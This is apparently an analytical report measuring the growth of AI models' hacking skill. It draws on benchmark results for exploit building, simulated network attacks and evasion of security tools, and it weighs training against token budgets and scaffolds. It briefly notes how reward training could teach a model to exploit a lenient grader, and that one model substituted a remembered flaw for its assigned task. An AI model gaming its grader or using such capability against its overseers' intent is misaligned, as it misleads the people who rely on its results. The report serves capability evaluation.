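Lyptus's headline figures use a 50% success rate and a budget of two million tokens, so they can't be compared with AISI's 80% horizons without adjustment. By METR's ratio, a three-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to only 30 to 45 minutes at 80%. Lyptus has published its data, so other researchers can check the work. AISI keeps the details of its riskiest tasks secret, which makes its results harder to check but also makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training.

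### Combining many tests

Time horizons require an estimate of how long each task takes a human, which most hacking tests don't have. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead combined about fifteen tests into one index, the Cyber-ECI. It adapted the method from its general Epoch Capabilities Index, which Nguyen and Fithian describe as based on item response theory, a set of statistical methods also used for school exams. These methods estimate each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time, choosing the values that best fit the results.

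This works even if no model has taken every test. Suppose an old model took tests A and B, and a new one took B and C. Their results on B show how far apart the models are, which helps show how much harder C is than A. This lets Epoch place a model from when tests were easy puzzles on the same scale as one that builds browser exploits. Unlike a time horizon, the resulting number has no natural unit, so Epoch compares each model with the trend since early 2025 and reports how many months ahead of that trend it is.

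Before using the scores, Epoch converted steps completed on AISI's ranges into percentages. It also treated 95% as the maximum on CyberGym and 65% on ExploitGym, to allow for tasks that models can't reasonably solve. The 65% figure is partly a guess, but Epoch found that any maximum of 50% or more made little difference to its results.

The scores also differ in how many attempts they allow. Most give a model's chance of success in one try, but OpenAI's capture-the-flag score gives its chance of succeeding at least once in 12 tries. A model with a 20% chance on each independent try would succeed at least once in 12 tries 93% of the time. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because a model tends to solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Epoch's method can adjust for much of this difference, because extra attempts make a test easier for every model.

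A model's name does not always identify which version the testers measured. Epoch lists two versions of Mythos Preview, an early checkpoint and the much stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Some early comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used the weaker version, which made the two companies' models look about equally good at hacking.

The index also isn't fully independent of the other measurements. It counts AISI's four difficulty levels as four separate tests, and it includes AISI's ranges and two sets of results from Lyptus. If the Cyber-ECI and AISI's time horizons both show a jump for the same model, they may agree partly because they share data.

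Most of the tests in the index measure how well a model builds exploits. Epoch knew of no unsaturated test of finding vulnerabilities in source code when it published the index in June 2026, so a rise in the index is weak evidence that models have become better at finding them. That month, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test with 920 real flaws from 139 projects, in which a model has to find a flaw, trigger it, and write a fix.

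## How much has measured hacking skill risen with each release since 2023?

### From beginners' puzzles to expert ones

In early 2023, the best AI models had a 50% time horizon of less than ten minutes on hacking tasks. Even in spring 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. By mid-2025, the best models had a horizon of more than an hour, according to AISI. The oldest model in AISI's charts is GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the first months of ChatGPT.

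AI models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to about 50% by late 2025. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's evaluation. Some of that rise may come from longer attempts, because AISI's recent expert-level results use the larger of its two token budgets.

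### Two models finish a simulated attack

The puzzles were becoming too easy to separate the newest models, so AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", is a better measure of progress in early 2026. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, soon stopped making progress there, according to The Decoder. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the attack's 32 steps. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

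AISI made those attempts with an early checkpoint. It later reported that the version Anthropic's partners received succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", the range with an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts that spring. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. Mythos Preview finished six times to GPT-5.5's three, which is weak evidence that it was the better model. If both models had a 45% chance of finishing each attempt, a gap of three or more would occur by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons.

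Releases from the same period scored very differently on CyScenarioBench, which counts only completed attacks. Epoch AI collected the published results and confirmed with Irregular that scores from different companies are comparable. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% at the end of 2025, and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0% in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, but its later Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better hacker. Anthropic's Mythos 5, released on June 9, scored 36.7%.

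Developers' danger ratings rose over the same months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from March 5, describes GPT-5.4 as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" hacking capability, which build on those for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the company's alert threshold for hacking but stayed below its critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

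### A quiet summer, then GPT-6

The next releases brought much smaller gains. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, whose strongest version is called Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Sol as slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. Both models solved all 22 of Irregular's short tasks at least once, with similar average success rates. Sol found serious new flaws in phones and databases, but GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe of them. Sol's cost per success was about the same as GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

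GPT-5.6 may have done more to make existing hacking skill cheaper to use than to raise the highest skill level. OpenAI also rated the two smaller models in the series High for hacking, and Pignati (2026) notes in *GPT-5.6 Security* that no small, fast model had reached that level before.

Anthropic's later summer releases stayed close to its earlier models in hacking skill. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was better at hacking than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5, and far behind it at exploiting flaws. Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests, according to the newer model's system card.

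OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was a much bigger step. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical" hacking capability. Under the definition OpenAI gave before the release, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On September 3, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concluded that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold.

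Irregular also tested Astra and, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports an average success rate of 59% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 27% for Sol. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite uses current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws, and some of its challenges can only be solved by discovering a new flaw. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
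|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol's success rate is nearly the same at the first three levels, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty apparently had little to do with how often Sol succeeded. In Irregular's earlier report, Sol had solved only 19 of 197 challenges. The newer figure is higher most likely because the suite had changed, so the fair comparison is between 86 and 34, which both come from the same version.

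OpenAI's own tests show that a high score can mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which is based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Sol scored 78.5%, and Mythos 5 had scored 78% in June, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. But these flaws are old, and Astra's training data probably included some of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, from 2023, then recalled one from 2024 and used that instead.

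OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Memory doesn't explain the whole drop from 100%, because the original test gives partial credit and combines five attempts, while OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full code execution. But Astra's sevenfold lead on flaws that neither model is likely to have seen is good evidence that it was better at building exploits.

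OpenAI's experts also gave Astra source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and asked it to break into a widely used browser. They supervised but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In a separate test, it gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

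Irregular, however, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It also reports a browser exploit, but with the browser's sandbox, which confines the damage from such an attack, switched off. The two teams used different targets and gave Astra different resources, so the results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that Astra can defeat strong protections under favourable conditions, but not reliably.

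### Zero Energy

By December, AISI had replaced "The Last Ones" with harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes a company network whose design had gone through a security review. A model therefore has to find an attack path that AISI may not know about.

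The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, whose system card OpenAI published on November 17, completed all 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

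Thesis9 also lists reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If Sol's runs had the same error, the error can't explain why one model always succeeded and the other always failed, but it could have made the network look easier to attack than it was.

The test can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a better hacker than GPT-6 Astra, because both scored the maximum. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would produce such a streak roughly 5% of the time. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the results don't show how Claude Mythos 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4 would do. AISI expects to test other companies' models later.

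The table lists closed models only. Scores on different tests are not comparable with each other.

| Release | Date | Test | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of the time | Early 2024 | AISI apprentice tasks | Just over 10% | AISI |
| Best models of the time | Late 2025 | AISI apprentice tasks | About 50% | AISI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | CyScenarioBench | 0% | Epoch AI |
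| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | "The Last Ones" | 16 of 32 steps on average | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | April 2026 | "The Last Ones" | 22 of 32 steps; 3 of 10 attempts finished | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, as released | April 2026 | "The Last Ones" | 6 of 10 attempts finished | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, as released | April 2026 | CyScenarioBench | 29.2% | Epoch AI |
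| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 attempts finished | AISI |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | CyScenarioBench | 0% | Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | CyScenarioBench | 36.7% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | CyScenarioBench | 28% | Irregular |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | ExploitGym | 30.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer 2026 | ExploitGym | 22.0% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Late summer 2026 | ExploitGym | 30.4% | OpenAI |
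| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | ExploitGym | 42.4% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | CyScenarioBench | 59% | Irregular |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | EconoTimes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 runs | Thesis9 |

### How long does skill take to double?

AISI and Lyptus Research have both estimated how long the best models' time horizon takes to double. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on software tasks. The last column converts each doubling time D, in months, into a yearly growth factor, 2^(12/D).

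| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, hacking (November 2025) | Since early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, hacking (February 2026) | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's data, software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

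The estimates differ mainly because they start at different times. Lyptus gets 9.8 months from all the years in its study and 5.7 months when it leaves out the earlier ones. AISI's estimate fell from 8 months in November to 4.7 in February, which AISI calls an acceleration. But the February estimate leaves out the slower period before late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that write out their working at length before they answer) appeared. The faster pace therefore probably began in 2024, not over the winter, and the longer average hid it.

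The two recent hacking estimates are fairly close, even though AISI requires 80% reliability and Lyptus 50%, and they use different tasks. METR's figure is also close, so hacking skill seems to have been growing about as fast as skill at programming in general.

Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed far above AISI's trend. If the trend passed through Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025, doubling every 4.7 months would have brought the horizon to about 40 minutes by April 2026. But Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five of the six. AISI couldn't say whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

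Using an index of about fifteen tests, Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend would have reached the model's April score around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 across the full interval. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. There is little doubt that both models were ahead of the trend, but the size of the gap between them is much less certain.

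The formula behind time horizons also permits a rough guess about GPT-6 Astra. In that formula, the log-odds of success on a task, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal β(ln h − ln t). If a new model raises the success rate on the same tasks from p₁ to p₂, its horizon h₂ relative to the old one, h₁, is

h₂/h₁ = exp{[ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁/(1 − p₁))]/β}

Astra scored 59% on CyScenarioBench, up from Sol's 27%. If β is 0.86, the value estimated earlier from METR's software results, Astra's horizon is nearly five times as long as Sol's. That is more than two doublings in the ten weeks between their releases, while a trend of doubling every 4.7 months would predict half a doubling. The true figure could be very different, because β may not be the same for hacking and the average covers only ten scenarios. Part of the jump was also OpenAI catching up with the trend, since GPT-5.6 had brought almost no improvement.

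### Steps of very different sizes

If a model's weights are frozen, skill can grow only in steps, through new releases. No single company's record shows the fairly smooth growth that frequent steps of similar size would produce. The skill of OpenAI's models at long attacks barely changed with GPT-5.6 and then doubled with GPT-6. Anthropic made a large jump with Mythos Preview and much smaller ones with Mythos 5 and 5.1.

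The best score from any company has risen more evenly. On CyScenarioBench it went from zero at the end of 2025 to 29.2% in April, 36.7% in June and 59% in September. It rose about seven points a month on average, and between four and nine points a month in each interval. The companies' jumps came at different times, so one company's jump partly filled the time between another's. The rise also looks more even because a record of the best score so far leaves out every release that failed to beat it, such as Muse Spark.

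Tests that require a complete attack also make the gains between releases look bigger. If an attack has 32 equally difficult steps and any failure ends the attempt, a model that gets each step right with probability q finishes with probability q³². At 90% per step, it finishes about 3% of the time. At 95%, it finishes 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52%. A model can therefore go from almost never finishing to finishing half the time because its failure rate per step fell from one in ten to one in fifty. In real attacks, some steps are much harder than others and a model can often retry. Still, the difference in underlying skill between Sol, which failed on Zero Energy, and Astra, which had a perfect record, may be smaller than their results suggest. For a company with a network like that, however, what matters is how often a model gets through.

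Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra both improved more on long tasks than on short ones, the opposite of what we would expect if frozen weights mainly held models back on long jobs. AISI found in April that Mythos Preview continued an existing rise on the short puzzles but improved significantly on the long simulated attacks. Astra's success rate on Irregular's long scenarios more than doubled, while its results on short tasks changed much less. Part of the reason is that the short tasks left little room for improvement. Sol had already scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, and Astra reached 100% on both.

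OpenAI's models did not improve at the third kind of short task, evasion, which means avoiding detection by security tools. GPT-5.5 succeeded 54% of the time, Sol scored 56% in Irregular's first report and 51% in the second, and Astra scored 52%. These scores left plenty of room for improvement, and the same releases brought large gains in exploiting flaws and finishing attacks. Of all these results, the evasion scores come closest to testing how a model copes with defenders who respond, and they are the only ones that match the sceptic's prediction of little growth.

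### Was the jump of April 2026 overstated?

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in finding and exploiting flaws. It considered the model dangerous enough to start Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws in important software. Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch had not led to a catastrophe.

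Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June and partly agreed with the sceptics. It found that the even scores came mostly from tests that both models had nearly saturated, or from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. On newer tests with room for higher scores, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the released version of Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits. Anthropic's own studies of real software supported this, since earlier models could rarely achieve arbitrary code execution and Mythos Preview often could. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about skill, because attackers' behaviour also depends on safeguards and on how quickly they adopt a new tool.

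The evidence for a leap in finding flaws was weaker. Newly recorded high-severity and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations had just received a lot of money and encouragement to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with a similar budget. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already picked out the relevant code, so this doesn't show that a small model would have found those flaws unaided.

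In the best-known disappointing result, Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a widely used code library for transferring data. Four were false alarms, and the other was real but of low severity. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already scanned the code with several AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that AI had already become very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview.

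That is a reasonable conclusion, but curl is a difficult case to learn from. If earlier tools had already caught nearly all of its flaws, a slightly better scanner and a vastly better one would both find almost nothing. One heavily checked library also can't represent software in general. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

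Epoch AI concluded that skill at building exploits had clearly jumped. It said skill at finding flaws had improved less clearly, mainly in that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws were serious. The two skills are connected because a model that can build a working exploit can prove that a suspected flaw is real, which saves people much of the checking time.

The same pattern appeared in September. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find flaws in large JavaScript engines, GPT-6 Astra scored 85.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 79.1%. That gain is small compared with the sevenfold gain in exploiting recent flaws, although Sol's score left little room for a larger one. OpenAI also has a new test in which models must both find and exploit flaws in software like that on its internal systems. Astra succeeded against 10 of the 22 targets and Sol against one, but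 it is unclear from this which skill made the difference.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). It reproduced 1,724 known Linux flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Sol, using the same software, had built working exploits for 166. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high in severity, even though Mythos Preview had already searched the browser that spring.

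## Do the gains come from new training, or from more computing and better tools?

When a new release scores higher, its weights are seldom the only change. Testers may have given it more tokens, engineers may have improved its scaffold, and users may have spent more money running it. All of these can also help a model whose weights stay the same. Two pairs of models differ in little besides their training, so they show the effect of training most clearly.

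### Two pairs of closely related models

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain comes from post-training. A larger network or new pretraining therefore can't explain the difference between the two models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% |
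| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two hours per task | 29 tasks | 105 tasks |
| ExploitGym, six hours per task | 39 tasks | 130 tasks |

The gain on CyberGym, where a model only has to trigger a flaw, looks small partly because the older model was already close to the practical maximum. On the two tests that require building exploits, the score at least doubled. GLM-5.3 still trails the best closed models on both.

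These are Z.ai's own results. The company describes its test settings for GLM-5.3 in detail but does not say that GLM-5.2 had the same ones, so a better scaffold could account for some of the gain. The models may also have seen some answers in training. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, wrote its own programming test to avoid this problem and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6 on it. But answers in the base model's training data would help both versions of GLM, so they would exaggerate the difference between the two only if Z.ai had added more of them in post-training.

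The second pair is two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier one finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished "Cooling Tower". The later one finished them in 6 and 3 of 10 attempts, respectively. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new model release.

With so few attempts, luck could explain either result on its own. If both checkpoints were equally good at "Cooling Tower", there would still be about a one in ten chance that all three successes came from the later one. Luck is a less likely explanation given Epoch AI's index, which places the early checkpoint close to GPT-5.5 and the later one well above it. AISI doesn't say what Anthropic did between the two checkpoints, but more training is the obvious explanation.

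Model generations are therefore too coarse a unit for measuring progress. Two checkpoints with the same name can differ more than two models with different names. Mythos 5, for example, is only modestly better than Mythos Preview. A safety test of an early checkpoint may also understate the abilities of the version the developer eventually releases.

### How post-training can produce such gains

A base model has already learned a great deal about software before anyone trains it to look for flaws, and later training builds on that knowledge. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the first model in Z.ai's series, describes an initial training stage on 27 trillion tokens that prioritized code and reasoning. Z.ai then used long records of agents at work to extend the model's context from 4,000 tokens to 200,000 before starting post-training.

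Reinforcement learning turns some of that knowledge into reliable skill by adjusting the weights after each attempt. In its simplest form, the adjustment is

Δθ = η (r − b) ∇_θ ln π_θ(a)

Here a is the series of actions in one attempt, r is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, b is the model's usual success rate on the task, and η sets the size of the change. The last term is the direction of weight change that makes the same actions more likely. Developers use more elaborate versions, but many follow the same principle.

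Suppose a model finds a certain kind of flaw one time in ten, so b is 0.1. After a success, r − b is 0.9, which strongly pushes the model toward doing the same again, while after a failure it is −0.1, a weak push away. If the model always fails or always succeeds, r equals b and nothing changes. Training is therefore useful on tasks the model sometimes solves, and developers need harder ones as it improves. This may help explain why a skill can stay near zero for a long time and then grow quickly, since training has little to reinforce until the first successes.

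Z.ai needed more practice environments than its developers could build. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai had AI agents build the environments and, for some tasks, the reward signals too. A separate agent graded the attempts and checked that each task was solvable. Z.ai accepted a grader's verdicts only if the grader passed a correct solution and rejected untouched or unfinished work. Otherwise the model could have earned rewards for work it hadn't done, and training would have taught it to exploit the grader.

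The company also cut long records of work into condensed segments, so that GLM-5.3 could learn from tasks too long to fit into its context. The model's programming exercises included diagnosing a slowdown in a training system, fixing it and proving that the fix didn't make the results worse. Such work resembles a long attack because the model has to investigate an unfamiliar system, test its guesses and keep track of what it has tried.

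Finding flaws is well suited to this method because a computer can check many of the results. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe using a memory-error detector to separate real flaws from imagined ones. They sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all were real. They used the detector to test models, but an equally reliable check could supply rewards during training without a person reading each attempt.

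### Did developers train for hacking?

Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws. Carlini and colleagues call these skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is plausible, because a programmer who can follow how data moves through a large program can also notice where it goes wrong. But outsiders can't check the claim, and the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out indirect training, since ordinary programming exercises include fixing bugs, and some bugs are security flaws.

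By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (February 2026) describes the model as the first the company directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. It scored 77.6% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks, up from 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The security training may explain this gain, since the score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of general programming, rose only from 56.4% to 56.8%. But the score on a test of working at a terminal, a skill also useful for hacking, rose by 13 points. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to train a second model the same way but without the security tasks.

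Z.ai deliberately let GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Yet Z.ai also calls the model's hacking skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. Both statements can be true because, according to DeepLearning.AI's article, Z.ai intended the gains in finding flaws, but the gains in building exploits went well beyond its aim. GLM-5.3 also improved at programming in general, scoring 66.9% on the DeepSWE programming test, compared with 46.2% for GLM-5.2.

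OpenAI got mixed results when it trained a finished model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on more security exercises to make GPT-5.6-Cyber, which suggests that hacking skill doesn't come mainly from such exercises. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the specialised model did better than Sol on ExploitGym and at judging the severity of new flaws. It did worse on a test that also graded written reports, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter. It also did worse on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600.

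The extra training changed the model's willingness to help much more. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of sensitive test requests, such as exploit development, while Sol completed 1.5%. A model that refuses a hacking task can look unskilled, so a developer can raise some scores just by training it to refuse less often. Part of GPT-5.6-Cyber's advantage may also come from more computing, because it tends to reason at greater length than Sol and uses more tokens.

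These accounts suggest that security training can improve a model's hacking skills, but developers don't have to aim for that improvement to get it. Training a model to program better may also make it better at hacking, especially if it can work for hours without supervision.

### What more tokens do for a frozen model

When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens per task, the model's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. At Lyptus's recent doubling time of 5.7 months, a rise of that size would otherwise take about ten months of new releases.

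The comparison probably overstates the effect of the extra tokens. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus re-ran only the failures with the larger budget, so the model could gain successes but not lose any. A model with a 29% chance on each of two independent tries succeeds at least once about half the time. With the β of 0.86 estimated earlier, allowing two such tries would multiply the 50% horizon by about 2.8, to about 8.6 hours, even without any extra tokens. The true effect of a second try is probably smaller, because real tries aren't independent and a model tends to fail the same tasks again. Re-running every task with the larger budget would have given a fairer comparison.

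AISI and Irregular found better evidence when they gave models from before and during November 2025 much larger budgets than usual. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

S(B) = S(B₀) + k log₂(B/B₀)

S(B) is the success rate with a budget of B tokens, B₀ is the starting budget, and k is the gain from each doubling. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so k is about 5.4 percentage points. Gaining another 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. This is still cheap for security work. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

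Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks for the first time when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. On "The Last Ones", scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, the most that AISI allowed. So these models could score higher than the published results, and an attacker with more money might get further with the same weights.

But the size of the benefit depends on the model. Many earlier models soon stopped making progress because they lost track of their work, couldn't recover from mistakes or planned badly. In experiments by AISI and Irregular, newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones had gained much less. AISI couldn't say precisely how much of this came from the scaffold, but it compared models with the same type of scaffold and concluded that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model. So some of the gain that seems to come from more computing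 comes from training, because without that training the models couldn't have used the extra computing well.

Even with a good model, using more tokens eventually stops being worth the money. AISI and Irregular divided the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes and found that this cost per success fell at first as budgets grew, then rose. Once it starts rising, much of the money goes to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve.

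Heelan (2026) argues in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that the number of tokens an organisation can process will limit its production of exploits more than the number of hackers it employs. That seems right for exploits a model is capable of producing, but for harder ones, more tokens may just produce more failures.

### What better scaffolds do

Better scaffolds can also raise scores. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, compares results on programming tasks from several studies. Changing only the scaffold raised GPT-4o's score from 23.2% to 38.8%, a gain of nearly 16 points. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in the same scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, a gain of about 24 points. These are old models, though, and the survey also found that a simple scaffold with well-chosen tools could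 do almost as well as an elaborate one.

The effect on hacking tasks can be similar. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) tested one model, alias2-mini, on 33 Cybench tasks with four different scaffolds. The best scaffold solved 15 tasks, the four run separately solved 17 between them, and a system that let different scaffolds share their findings solved 19. Going from 15 to 19 without changing the model is a worthwhile gain, but running several scaffolds also gives the model several tries. Sharing findings added two tasks over running the four separately.

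Better scaffolds have made less difference on the hardest tests. Apart from Mythos Preview, one model on ExploitBench's leaderboard achieved full code execution, on 2 of the 41 flaws with a proprietary scaffold. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview did so on 21 with the benchmark's ordinary scaffold. Carlini and colleagues also got better results with Mythos Preview than in their earlier searches for new flaws, using the same simple scaffold.

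In everyday use, a new model and a new scaffold often arrive together. For example, OpenAI's engineers used Codex, the company's programming agent, to adapt its scaffold for GPT-5.3-Codex. A customer who notices an improvement after such a launch can't tell which of the two caused it.

### More money, more flaws

Counts of flaws found in real software are the least reliable measure of what training contributes, because they also depend on how hard people look. A simple way to write this is

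flaws found = money spent × flaws found per dollar

If a company spends five times as much as before and finds ten times as many flaws, the new model finds only twice as many flaws per dollar. Dividing by spending overstates the effect of a larger budget, since the easiest flaws run out, but even this simple calculation requires knowing how much the company spent.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by May 22. Several said their rate of finding bugs had risen more than tenfold. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

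But Anthropic's credits also paid for more searching, and Epoch AI thinks the rise in spending may explain much of the increase. Without figures for what the partners spent on earlier searches, nobody can calculate how much more productive the model was. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), so the count would probably have kept growing even if the model had stayed the same.

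Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, shows how much the results depend on the number of attempts. A thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) calls Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic says that most of the flaws are still unpatched and that describing them would help attackers. It has had part of the list checked, mostly by independent security firms. Of 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as high or critical. This is good evidence that the model finds real flaws in large numbers, but it doesn't show what an older model would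 have found with the same money.

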